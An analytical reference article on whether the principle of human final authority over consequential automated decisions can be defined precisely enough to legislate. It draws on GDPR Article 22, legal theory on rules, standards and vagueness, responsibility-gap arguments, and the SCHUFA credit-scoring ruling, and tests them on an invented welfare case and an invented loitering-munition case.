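# Can human final authority over consequential decisions be defined precisely enough to legislate?

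## The principle, its parts and what makes a law precise

Human final authority is the principle that a human, not an automated system, must settle a decision of a given kind. Legislators, armed forces, churches and companies have adopted versions of it, mostly in response to software that can score, recommend or act faster than any official. It comes up in decisions that can seriously affect someone, such as those about loans, welfare payments, diagnoses and air strikes. Few people object to the principle in the abstract, but it is harder to write into law, because officials, firms and soldiers must be able to tell from the text what they have to do, and a court must be able to determine afterwards whether they did it.

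Recent statements of the principle differ more than they seem to. In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a US senator, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would require human involvement when autonomous weapons fire and a human "on the switch" for any nuclear launch. The bill's stated reason, quoted in SlashGear's *Mixing AI And The Military Can Be Dangerous*, is that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". The signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want "meaningful and non-negotiable" human control and an off-switch, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Pope Leo XIV wrote in an encyclical, reported on by OSV News, that decisions about credit, hiring and access to services should be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight". The Straits Times'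 *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the example of Amazon, which has reportedly told its junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

An organisation could satisfy one of these and fail the others. A sign-off comes before the act, whereas an off-switch may be used long after it. A bank could let software refuse a loan with no human present and still meet much of the pope's demand if it explained the refusal, supervised the software and heard the applicant's complaint. "Involvement" is weaker than any of these, since a person can take part in a decision without settling it.

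### Two cases and four questions

Two invented cases, one civil and one military, serve as test pieces throughout.

A woman applies for a welfare benefit. Software compares her application with past ones and gives it a risk score of 87 out of 100, which a caseworker sees at the top of the screen. The caseworker denies the claim, and may have read the whole file first or none of it. Software is poorly suited to some applications. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives the examples of undocumented hardship and income records that conflict with the declared income.

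In a war, an operator launches a munition to search an area for a type of vehicle, such as a mobile missile launcher, and strike it. The munition flies over the area for up to forty minutes, compares its sensor readings with stored descriptions of the launcher, and dives when it finds a close enough match. The operator chose the area, the type of target and the moment of launch, but he did not choose the particular vehicle and does not know who is standing beside it.

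Whether a human had the last word in either case depends on four things that a drafter must specify: which decisions the law covers, which human must make them, what authority that human must have, and what will prove that the human exercised it.

A drafter must first say which decisions the law covers and how serious their effects must be before it applies. Several statutes call the decisions that meet this threshold "consequential decisions". The welfare office denies claims, but it also suspends payments, sends files to fraud investigators and puts some claims at the back of the queue, and a long enough delay can hurt a claimant as much as a refusal. With the munition, the decisions that might count are the order to attack the area, the launch, the selection of one vehicle and the dive.

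A precise law would specify which human has final authority, because several people help settle each decision. The caseworker is one candidate, along with her supervisor, a contractor who clears a backlog at home, and the official who decided last year that any score above 80 should appear in red. For the munition, the candidates include the operator, the commander who approved the mission and the engineers who compiled the stored descriptions. A law that requires only "a human" leaves the organisation free to nominate the cheapest one, or the one who knows least about the case.

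Authority covers whether the chosen person may approve, refuse, substitute a different outcome or only comment. Being involved in a decision does not by itself give someone authority over it. When Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it set up an External Advisory Group, but EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The limits on the caseworker's authority may be less obvious. Her contract may allow her to depart from the score, while her manager asks for written reasons only when she does.

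The last part is proof. The welfare office can keep a signature, a log of how long the file stayed open, written reasons, or figures on how often caseworkers depart from the score. Each takes resources to keep and shows something different. A signature shows that somebody signed, but it doesn't rule out rubber-stamping, which is approving a system's output without assessing it. For the munition, the operator's side can easily record the launch order, but if the enemy jams the radio link, there may be no record of anything after that.

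A law can be strict on one of these points and silent on another, and many are.

### The split applied to Article 22(1) GDPR

The best-known attempt in civil law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's 2016 data protection statute. The article's first paragraph gives data subjects, the people the data describe, a right to be spared any "decision based solely on automated processing" (which can take the form of profiling) if it "produces legal effects" for them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

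Nearly all of that sentence specifies which decisions it covers. There must be "a decision", it must be based on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect or a comparably significant one. Denying a statutory benefit changes the claimant's legal position, so the caseworker's case clearly meets the last condition. The words "similarly significantly" are much looser than the legal-effect test. The munition is not covered at all, because the GDPR does not govern national security or military operations.

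The sentence leaves the other three questions almost entirely open. It doesn't mention a human, and its drafters required one only by implication, through the word "solely". If a person contributes enough, the decision is no longer solely automated and the right no longer applies. The sentence doesn't specify how much is enough, who must contribute it, or what power that person must have to change the result, so courts and regulators have had to work this out from that one adverb. It doesn't mention evidence either. Elsewhere the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't specify what would demonstrate that a caseworker did more than click to approve an automated result.

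Article 22 in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject* lets an organisation make solely automated decisions where they are necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or where the person has given explicit consent. In the cases of contract and consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. This partly answers the question of which human must be involved, but leaves open the questions of authority and proof.

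Drafting in the negative has some merit, because the legislature had only to describe the absence of a human contribution. Describing a good human decision would have been difficult in a statute that covers banks, hospitals, employers and ministries. The drawback is that whether the law applies depends on the distinction between a small human contribution and none, and an organisation that wants to save on staff will keep its human contribution right at that border.

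The wording of Article 22 has been in some doubt since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would move Article 22 away from its present form, a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 member state governments seemed to have dropped that change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists "the architecture of Article 22" among the parts that a leaked compromise text appeared to leave alone. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's account, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers sensitive data, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention automated decisions. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law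 Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted in late November that talks can start only when the European Parliament has its own position. Meanwhile the original Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while the United Kingdom has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military lawyers describe the human's position relative to a loop in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or stop that particular action.

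The caseworker as described is in the loop, because no denial goes out until she enters it. The office could put her on the loop by letting the software issue denials overnight and giving her until the next evening to withdraw any before the post leaves. It could take her out of the loop by having the software send the letters directly, so that staff learned of a denial only when a claimant complained. The munition has the same three versions. It can circle, transmit an image and wait for permission; it can signal which vehicle it has selected and dive eight seconds later unless the operator aborts; or it can fly with no radio link.

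Drafters borrow this useful shorthand, but it has two weaknesses as a legal term. The first is that the label depends on which decision is meant. The operator of a munition with no radio link is in the loop for the launch but not for the choice of vehicle, just as the caseworker is in the loop for the denial but not for the score. An army and its critics can therefore apply opposite labels to the same weapon and both be right.

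The other weakness is that the human's place in the loop may be only a setting. The US Navy's Phalanx gun system has modes in which it indicates targets but needs authorisation to fire, and it also has automatic modes, according to SlashGear. A law that sorted weapons by the human's place in the loop would have to regulate how crews set them on a given day, which is much harder to inspect than the hardware.

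The labels also don't specify how long a person has to intervene. EDPS regards the period before an output takes effect as the critical window for oversight, since a person can still prevent the harm. The Straits Times questions how much control a person can exercise in real time when armed forces compress the sequence from detection to strike from hours into minutes or seconds. The caseworker at the welfare office might have a day to intervene and the munition's operator eight seconds, but both would be "on the loop", and a statute that used the phrase alone would treat them alike.

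### Rules, standards and their costs

To analyse how exact a law's wording has to be, legal theorists first distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour", has most of its content before anyone acts, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", gets most of its content when somebody applies it. "No denial without a caseworker's signature" is a rule. "No denial without meaningful human consideration" is a standard, and so is the requirement in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

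The legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the standard account of how to choose between them. Rules usually cost more to create, wrote Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, because the lawmaker has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use: each person who wants to comply must work out what the words require, and so must each judge who looks back at what the person did. How often the law will apply therefore decides which is cheaper. Suppose that a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time somebody applies it, and that a standard costs *S* and *s*, with *R* greater than *S* and *s* greater than *r*. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications exceeds

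(*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

As an illustration, if drafting the rule costs a million euros more but saves twenty euros' worth of interpretation per decision, it breaks even at 50,000 decisions. Every decision someone makes with the law in mind counts towards that total, not just the few that reach a court.

A national welfare office may well exceed such a number within a year, and many of its files resemble one another, so the argument favours rules for the caseworker. Strikes by search munitions vary more in terrain, weather, the enemy's habits and the presence of civilians. Working out the right answer in advance for every combination would take a great deal of work, and some combinations would never come up. A standard looks more practical for these strikes, at least until armed forces have enough experience for patterns to emerge.

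Kaplow also argues that when people can more easily find out how a rule applies to what they are about to do, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they act. A caseworker with sixty files a day will not telephone a lawyer to ask whether her consideration of the fortieth was meaningful. She will follow the recommendation on her screen and what her manager suggests. If a court defines the standard three years later, its definition will have had little effect on those files.

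A law's precision is separate from whether it is a rule or a standard, though people often confuse the two. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) distinguishes how finely a law separates kinds of behaviour from when its content is decided. A rule can be crude, such as one that requires a single signature for every denial, whatever the claim, and a standard can be elaborate. Legislatures often respond to complaints that a standard is vague by adding a list of factors the decision-maker must weigh. If the factors have no assigned weights, the standard is longer than the word "meaningful" alone, but a caseworker still does not know how to decide a particular claim.

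Small changes of wording can also shift what a law covers. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of artificial intelligence, treats definitions as choices that depend on context and gives the example of changing "decisions" to "outputs". That change would have a large effect in the welfare office, where the score of 87 is plainly an output but arguably not a decision. The handbook also urges American legislators to settle such terms themselves, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That is sound advice, but the handbook goes too far in suggesting that Congress can no longer delegate the task. The Court accepted that a statute may expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so a drafter who includes that grant can still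 set a standard now and leave the rules for later.

### Vagueness and open texture

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, where a competent speaker who knows all the facts still cannot say whether it applies. "Reviewed the file" is vague. A caseworker who spent no time on the file did not review it, and one who spent an hour did, but there are cases in between that nobody can classify with confidence, and no particular second seems to make the difference. Ambiguity is a separate problem and is easier to fix. "Final" can mean last in time or closed to appeal, and a drafter can state which.

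A term that is clear today may become unclear. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961), borrowing the phrase from Friedrich Waismann. His example was a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but it may or may not cover a toy car with an electric motor. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubt. He traced the doubt to two limits on legislators, who cannot foresee every combination of facts and therefore have not fully decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. When such a case arises, a judge has to make a choice that the rule does not settle.

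"Human decision" has this texture. People who used the phrase in the twentieth century could picture one official and one file, and had no occasion to decide whether it covers a caseworker who approves two hundred of a program's denials with one click, or one who supervises a second program that reviews the first. More careful drafters would have anticipated some of these cases and missed others.

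The words "meaningful" and "final" are vague, but that alone does not make the principle of human final authority too imprecise to legislate. Most laws have borderline cases. Negligence law requires "reasonable care", family courts apply "the best interests of the child", and much of contract law depends on a "reasonable time". In *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights required laws to be precise enough for citizens to regulate their conduct, with advice if need be, but accepted in the same passage that many laws are inevitably more or less vague.

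"Reasonable care" is a workable legal standard because it has supports that human final authority largely lacks. Judges have applied it for generations, so a driver or a surgeon can find out roughly what it requires. Courts can also compare a defendant's conduct with the customs of a profession; English judges, for instance, have long asked whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what the doctor did. And careless conduct tends to injure someone, who then has a reason to sue. Human final authority has few decided cases behind it and little settled custom. Its breach can also be invisible, because a claimant who is denied has no way of knowing whether anyone read her file. Cases and customs may develop with time, but time alone will not produce evidence of a breach.

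How vague a law can be also depends on the penalty for breaking it. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment for an act that was not a crime when the person did it, and the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it to require that the law define offences clearly. American courts strike down criminal statutes so vague that ordinary people must guess at their meaning, because people deserve fair warning and because a vague text lets police and prosecutors pick their targets. In *Hoffman Estates v Flipside* (1982) the US Supreme Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness where the penalties are civil, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. The Rome Statute, under which the International Criminal Court tries war crimes, requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

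The difference is one of degree. In England a jury can convict a doctor of manslaughter for *gross* negligence, a very open standard, and the Court of Appeal upheld the offence against a challenge for uncertainty in *R v Misra* (2004). Still, the difference matters for both test cases. If the caseworker's consideration was too thin, the usual remedy is a fresh decision on the claim, and courts can develop the meaning of "meaningful" through a series of such cases. An operator on trial for launching a munition without enough human control could go to prison over the meaning of "enough". Administrative fines fall in between. The GDPR allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of provisions including Article 22, and an organisation facing that may fairly ask for more warning than the word "solely" gives.

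### When a definition is precise enough

None of these theories was made for human final authority, and none yields a single test for it. The following yardstick is this reference's own. No court or legislature has adopted it. A definition is precise enough if

- those whom it binds can tell beforehand what it requires of them;
- a court can apply it on evidence that the parties can realistically obtain;
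- it covers the cases that its purpose demands;
- nominal compliance does not satisfy it.

The requirement of advance knowledge exists to give people fair warning, and it should be stricter when the penalty is higher. Obtainable evidence matters because much of what the principle concerns happens in one person's head. The coverage condition addresses the common complaint that rules catch too much or too little, and nobody can judge coverage without knowing what the human decision is for. Of these conditions, the one on nominal compliance is the least likely to appear in a general theory of legal drafting. It is needed here because organisations typically buy automated systems to save labour, so they have a lasting reason to keep the human part of the decision as small as the law permits.

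Meeting some of the four conditions can make others harder to meet. For example, a clause might allow a caseworker to deny a claim only after keeping the file open on screen for five minutes. She knows exactly what to do, and the computer's log will prove that she did it, but she can comply without reading the file. If the clause instead requires her to give each claim meaningful consideration, leaving the file open unread is no longer enough. But she cannot tell whether four minutes on a simple file is enough, and a court reviewing what she considered has little evidence beyond her own account and the record of her click.

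A definition based on results has a different problem. EDPS describes oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is more than a formality. The paper disclaims legal interpretation, and its description is a sensible goal for designers. As a legal duty, it would be very hard to satisfy in name only, but it would give almost no guidance beforehand. The caseworker cannot know before she reviews a file whether her involvement will improve on the software. Finding out would require comparing results across many files, and to judge a single denial, a court would have to reconstruct what would have happened without her.

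For the munition, whether "a human must approve every attack" covers the right cases depends on what "attack" means, even though it looks like the firm rule a criminal court would want. If "attack" means the launch, the operator complied and the record proves it, but the rule has no bearing on the choice of the vehicle. If it means the dive, he broke the rule when he launched a munition that could not request his approval.

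## What the human decision is meant to achieve

Legislators may require a human decision because they want fewer mistakes, think people deserve to hear reasons from another person, want someone to answer for the result, or want public power to stay with public officials. These aims call for different people with different powers. A definition of human authority that serves one aim can be useless for another, so nobody can judge a definition without knowing its purpose.

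According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025), Nevada's unemployment office plans to have software read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee will sign or revise. The office aims to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. That is more time than the referee needs if she is there only to put a name on the ruling, and it may be enough for her to notice that the software has confused two claimants. But she cannot read a long transcript and judge whether a witness was telling the truth in five minutes.

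### Correcting errors

The most common justification is that people can catch the software's mistakes. This assumes that a person can recognise some of them and will correct more mistakes than she adds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how law places people in automated processes, distinguishes between plain factual errors, biased results, and results that are sound in general but wrong for a particular case. For instance, software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, which is wrong if she is a Jehovah's Witness.

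Michigan's experience helps explain why legislators find this persuasive. The state's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to look for fraud. The program flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and charged those who failed to reply. The state then took money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved at any stage. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found errors in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the accusation. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Human review seems to have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and an error rate of 44 per cent still makes it a weak safeguard.

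It is doubtful that reviewers correct more errors than they add, and experiments testing this have given mixed and often discouraging results. Error correction also justifies human authority only if humans do it better than the alternatives. If a second program or a monthly audit caught more mistakes than the caseworker did, a legislator who cared only about mistakes would have no reason to leave the final decision to her.

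### Reasons and respect

A claimant may want reasons as well as a correct result. On one view, a government that refuses her help owes her reasons she can understand and dispute, and only another person can give them and consider her reply. European writers often add that an automated decision reduces her to her data. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument. In the strong version, a human's presence in itself makes a decision more humane. In the weak version, the human has to do something for the affected person, such as listen to circumstances the application didn't ask about. A clerk who said nothing would satisfy the strong version. The weak version is more useful for drafting a law because it specifies what the clerk has to do.

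Some evidence suggests that people care who decides. In a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, cited by Crootof and colleagues, people thought a legal decision less legitimate the more AI contributed to it, though the origin of the data mattered far more to them. But this is evidence only about whether a decision seems legitimate, and an official can make it seem so by inventing reasons afterwards.

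Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that a decision by an official protects people's dignity better than a decision by a machine. A hurried stranger may go through a claimant's failings in public and take a dislike to her, whereas a machine does not judge her personally. Huq also points out that governments often act without giving reasons, as the US Supreme Court does when it declines to hear a case, and that software contains its designers' reasons. The last point is weaker, because the designers can explain why the welfare office's software takes income into account, but not why this claimant's file shows income she never received.

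### Keeping someone answerable

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes the best-known argument that machines can leave nobody answerable. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does, which is fair only if they can predict and control its behaviour. Matthias argued that they cannot predict the behaviour of machines that go on learning, even in principle, so it is unfair to hold them responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents this as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

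Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that an army can fight justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes. If a weapon chooses its own targets, the programmer is not responsible for a choice he could not foresee, especially if he warned the army of the risk. The commander is not responsible either, because his orders did not determine the choice. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

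The usual reply is that the people who put the weapon into use remain responsible for that decision. An artillery officer cannot predict where each fragment of a shell will land, but he is responsible for firing it near a village. Similarly, the munition's operator knows that it will pick a vehicle without him, and he can be held responsible for launching it over a busy road. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that is party to a conflict is also responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do. Civil law has long made employers pay for their employees' mistakes and owners for their animals' attacks, whether or not they could have prevented the particular harm. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accordingly treat responsibility for learning machines as a matter of policy, which a society has to shape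 knowing that engineers' predictions are limited.

These replies are better at establishing who should pay compensation than who is to blame. A state can compensate a family when no individual was reckless, but a criminal court normally cannot convict someone without proof of a guilty mind. Some responsibility gap therefore remains in the least predictable cases. Philosophers have tried to specify the kind of control that would close it, as in the tracking and tracing account of meaningful human control. But the gap is narrower than Matthias's argument suggests, and legislators can reduce it without putting a human in every decision. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

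Adding a human can also put the blame on the wrong person. The researcher M. C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed, bought and deployed it. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its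 destroyers.

Crootof and colleagues accept that a human can fairly be held responsible for a decision if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. A caseworker with ninety seconds per file doesn't have enough time. If a statute makes her answerable for every denial she signs but doesn't limit her workload, she takes the blame in place of whoever set that workload.

### Keeping public power in accountable hands

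Legislatures give ministers and agencies the power to grant or refuse benefits. Voters can remove these officials, and courts can overrule them. When software decides claims, part of that power passes to whoever chose its data and set its thresholds, possibly a contractor unknown to voters. Requiring an official to make the decision is meant to return that power to ministers and agencies. But a caseworker at the end of the process is in a poor position to do this, because she did not choose the thresholds and may not know the reasons for them. The argument better supports requiring officials to control the software's design and settings.

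Human decisions also restrain the state because they are slow and expensive. Huq argues, for example, that if keeping a human role in the use of armed drones led to fewer lethal strikes without seriously harming the war effort, there might be an obligation to keep it. He adds that officials with discretion can help the law adapt to cases its makers did not foresee. But he doubts that an individual right to a human decision would do much to correct the imbalance of power between governments and scattered individuals. Americans have had extensive procedural rights in criminal cases for half a century, and the authorities have found other ways to exert pressure. This is a good objection to relying on claimants to police the system, but it doesn't remove the worry about state power.

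### Nine roles and what they require

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a human in the loop may have. They specify the powers the human needs to correct errors, justify decisions and absorb liability. The other entries in the table are inferences from each role's purpose.

| Role | Purpose | Power needed | Time and skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and poor fit | To change the result | Time to study the case; knowledge of the subject |
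| Resilience | Take over when the system fails | To stop it or work without it | Quick reactions; regular practice |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | To see how the system reached its result | Time to explain; understanding of the system |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | To hear her and respond | Time with her; ability to listen |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | To settle the result | Time and judgment to settle it |
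| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something | None | Almost none |
| Friction | Slow the process down | To withhold approval | Time; little skill |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | None | Whatever the job involves |
| Interface | Help people use the system | To enter and pass on information | Patience; plain language |

One person may have several of these roles, and the roles can conflict. A reviewer who slows everything down may hurt people who are waiting for money. Professionals who want to keep their jobs also have a reason to present a "warm body" role as a corrective one. Laws often leave the role unclear. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal newsletter In Principle, traces the oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act to respect for human autonomy, but Article 14(2) of the Act gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and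 fundamental rights. Crootof and colleagues saw a mixture of corrective and dignitary goals in the Act's 2021 draft. A hospital whose software outperforms its reviewers would need to know which goal comes first.

They mainly propose regulating the whole system of people and machines. They warn against the "MABA-MABA" trap, named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", in which a legislator adds a human to make up for a weakness in the software without considering how the two will affect each other. US railway regulations instead require designers of automatic train controls to limit how much information the operator must process, put urgent information in the centre of her view, warn her in time to act and use no more than seven colours on the display. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can check them later.

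Regulators could write such precise rules because they knew what they wanted the operator to do. Crootof and colleagues concede that such regulation is costly and comes from fields where failures kill people. A welfare ministry could still borrow from it, for example by limiting how many files each caseworker handles or by recording how many wrong scores it expects her to catch.

### Three duties for one denial

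For the woman with a risk score of 87, correction, justification and accountability lead to three different statutory duties:

- *Correction.* No denial takes effect until a caseworker who has the whole file, and the power to grant the claim, has made her own finding on each condition of entitlement.
- *Justification.* Before a denial takes effect, a caseworker must tell the claimant in plain terms which facts counted against her, and must consider and answer her reply.
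- *Accountability.* The agency must name a senior official who controls the software's thresholds, can suspend its use and answers publicly for wrongful denials.

A caseworker who studied the file carefully, reached her own finding and sent a letter saying only that the claimant "does not meet the criteria" would comply with the correction duty but break the justification duty. The agency could comply with the accountability duty even if the software sent out denials overnight and nobody read the files. Crootof and colleagues hold that a person who justifies a decision needs insight into it but no power to change it. That is true of explaining the decision, but hearing the claimant's reply has little point if the caseworker cannot at least send the claim back.

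The duties also differ in how easily a court could apply them. A public register would prove who the senior official was. The letter to the claimant would be good evidence of what reasons she received, though software could have written it, as Nevada's system would. It is hardest to prove whether the caseworker made her own finding.

### Huq's case against a general right

Huq objects to a general right to a human decision of the kind in Article 22 of the GDPR. He confines his argument to decisions that governments make in large numbers, with enough past data for good predictions, and he does not think machines can settle moral questions. Within those limits, he finds no justification for such a right in accuracy, participation, reason-giving or the wider effects on society.

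His argument about accuracy is the most important for legislators. The law guarantees people a process with an acceptable rate of error, not a correct decision in every case. If software makes fewer mistakes than officials, and officials add mistakes when they override it, then a right to human review harms claimants as a group. His example is the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm that the US Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply and almost doubled in some districts.

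Huq tests this on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq accepts that the system failed her, but he doubts that a right of appeal would mostly help people like her. People with money and education would be more likely to appeal, some undeserving applicants would win, and a reviewer could not easily tell the deserving from the undeserving. He would rather spend the money on testing and improving the software, and tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses a broader right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

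Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that human flaws do not show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Although the argument is unsettled, many governments have endorsed some version of a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among them.

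Huq's argument works well against a general right that rests on accuracy alone, provided that the software is accurate. MIDAS was not, and complaints from individuals are one way an agency learns that its software is failing. His alternative is also no easier to define. He notes that the common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once, so a legislature that required "well-calibrated" decisions would have to choose between them, and people would dispute that choice as much as they dispute "meaningful". His four groups of justifications also leave out answerability. His argument hardly weakens a duty to name a responsible official, because that duty does not require anyone to override the software in a particular case.

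### Dignity and machine killing

Dignity is more prominent in the debate about weapons. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made an influential version of the argument in a 2013 report. In outline, his argument is that killing someone can be justified only if whoever does it understands that a human life is at stake and judges the reasons sufficient. A machine can compare sensor readings with a stored description, but it cannot understand or judge in this sense. It therefore treats the person it kills as an object, even if she is a lawful target and the machine makes no mistake.

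Critics reply that the victim is no better off when a human decides. A soldier beside a missile launcher dies the same way whether the operator or the munition chose the launcher as a target. Human decisions in war also seldom involve the consideration the argument demands, since gunners fire at map coordinates without thinking about any individual there.

Defenders can answer that a person may be wronged without being worse off. A murder and a fatal accident do the same harm, but only the murder wrongs its victim. On this view, the wrong depends on the attitude behind the killing. This answer is reasonable, but it applies to other weapons too. If the munition is wrong because no human makes a judgment about each person, then so are landmines and much artillery fire, and few armies would accept that about artillery.

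A human decision is not enough to secure dignity either. Huq cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court on a law that let the defence minister order the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court struck down the law because it treated the people on board as objects, even though a human would have given the order.

A drafter who accepts the dignity argument must also decide which attacks it covers. Crootof and colleagues observe that incoming missiles have no dignity for a human decision to protect, and the same is presumably true of an empty launcher. A launcher with a crew of four is a harder case, because the munition that searches for the vehicle also kills the crew.

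Dignity and correction can also require opposite things. Suppose tests showed that the munition mistook buses for launchers half as often as operators watching its video feed did. A legislator who wanted human approval only to protect civilians should then let the munition choose, while one who wanted it for dignity would keep the operator and accept more civilian deaths.

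## What counts as a decision and who makes it

A duty to correct, explain or answer for a decision is of little use unless we know which act was the decision. In the welfare office, the claimant's denial involved several steps. A contractor chose the past cases used to train the software. An official set 80 as the score above which a claim appears in red. The software gave this claim 87 and moved it to a queue of doubtful claims. The caseworker entered a denial, and another program turned her entry into a letter. If a statute requires a human to make "the decision", its effect depends on which of these steps that is.

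Most people would pick the caseworker's step. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, start from legal scholar Lee Bygrave's remark that deciding about a person ordinarily means adopting an attitude, opinion or stance towards her, which is different from preparing or supporting a decision. That separates the caseworker's denial from the contractor's choice of data, but it doesn't settle whether the score is a decision. A red 87 is hard to distinguish from a stance if the caseworker nearly always follows it. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, doubt that courts or regulators can find a clear, fair and consistent interpretation for many realistic multi-stage systems. Two courts have had to try, in cases about a loan and a tax debt.

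### SCHUFA: the score as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she thought wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

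In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA makes a decision when it calculates a person's credit score, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the word was broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the score's effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

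The Court's practical argument is stronger than its argument from the wording. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its scoring to OQ, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain it either, because lenders generally don't have the information. Companies could then escape Article 22 by splitting a decision between them.

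As a result, EU law prohibits such scoring unless an exception in Article 22 applies. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that this extends the article to service providers that generate scores for others to use. Another firm, Michalsons, explains that the Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits the scoring. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use scores and not how they create them.

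The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a loan officer at the end, because the Court treated the scoring itself as the decision. However, the legal status of a SCHUFA score now depends on how the bank uses it. The score is a decision if the bank follows it and only information if the bank investigates each applicant, and SCHUFA may not know which the bank does. A high rate of refusals does not prove that a bank defers to the score, since loan officers who read every file carefully would also agree with an accurate score most of the time.

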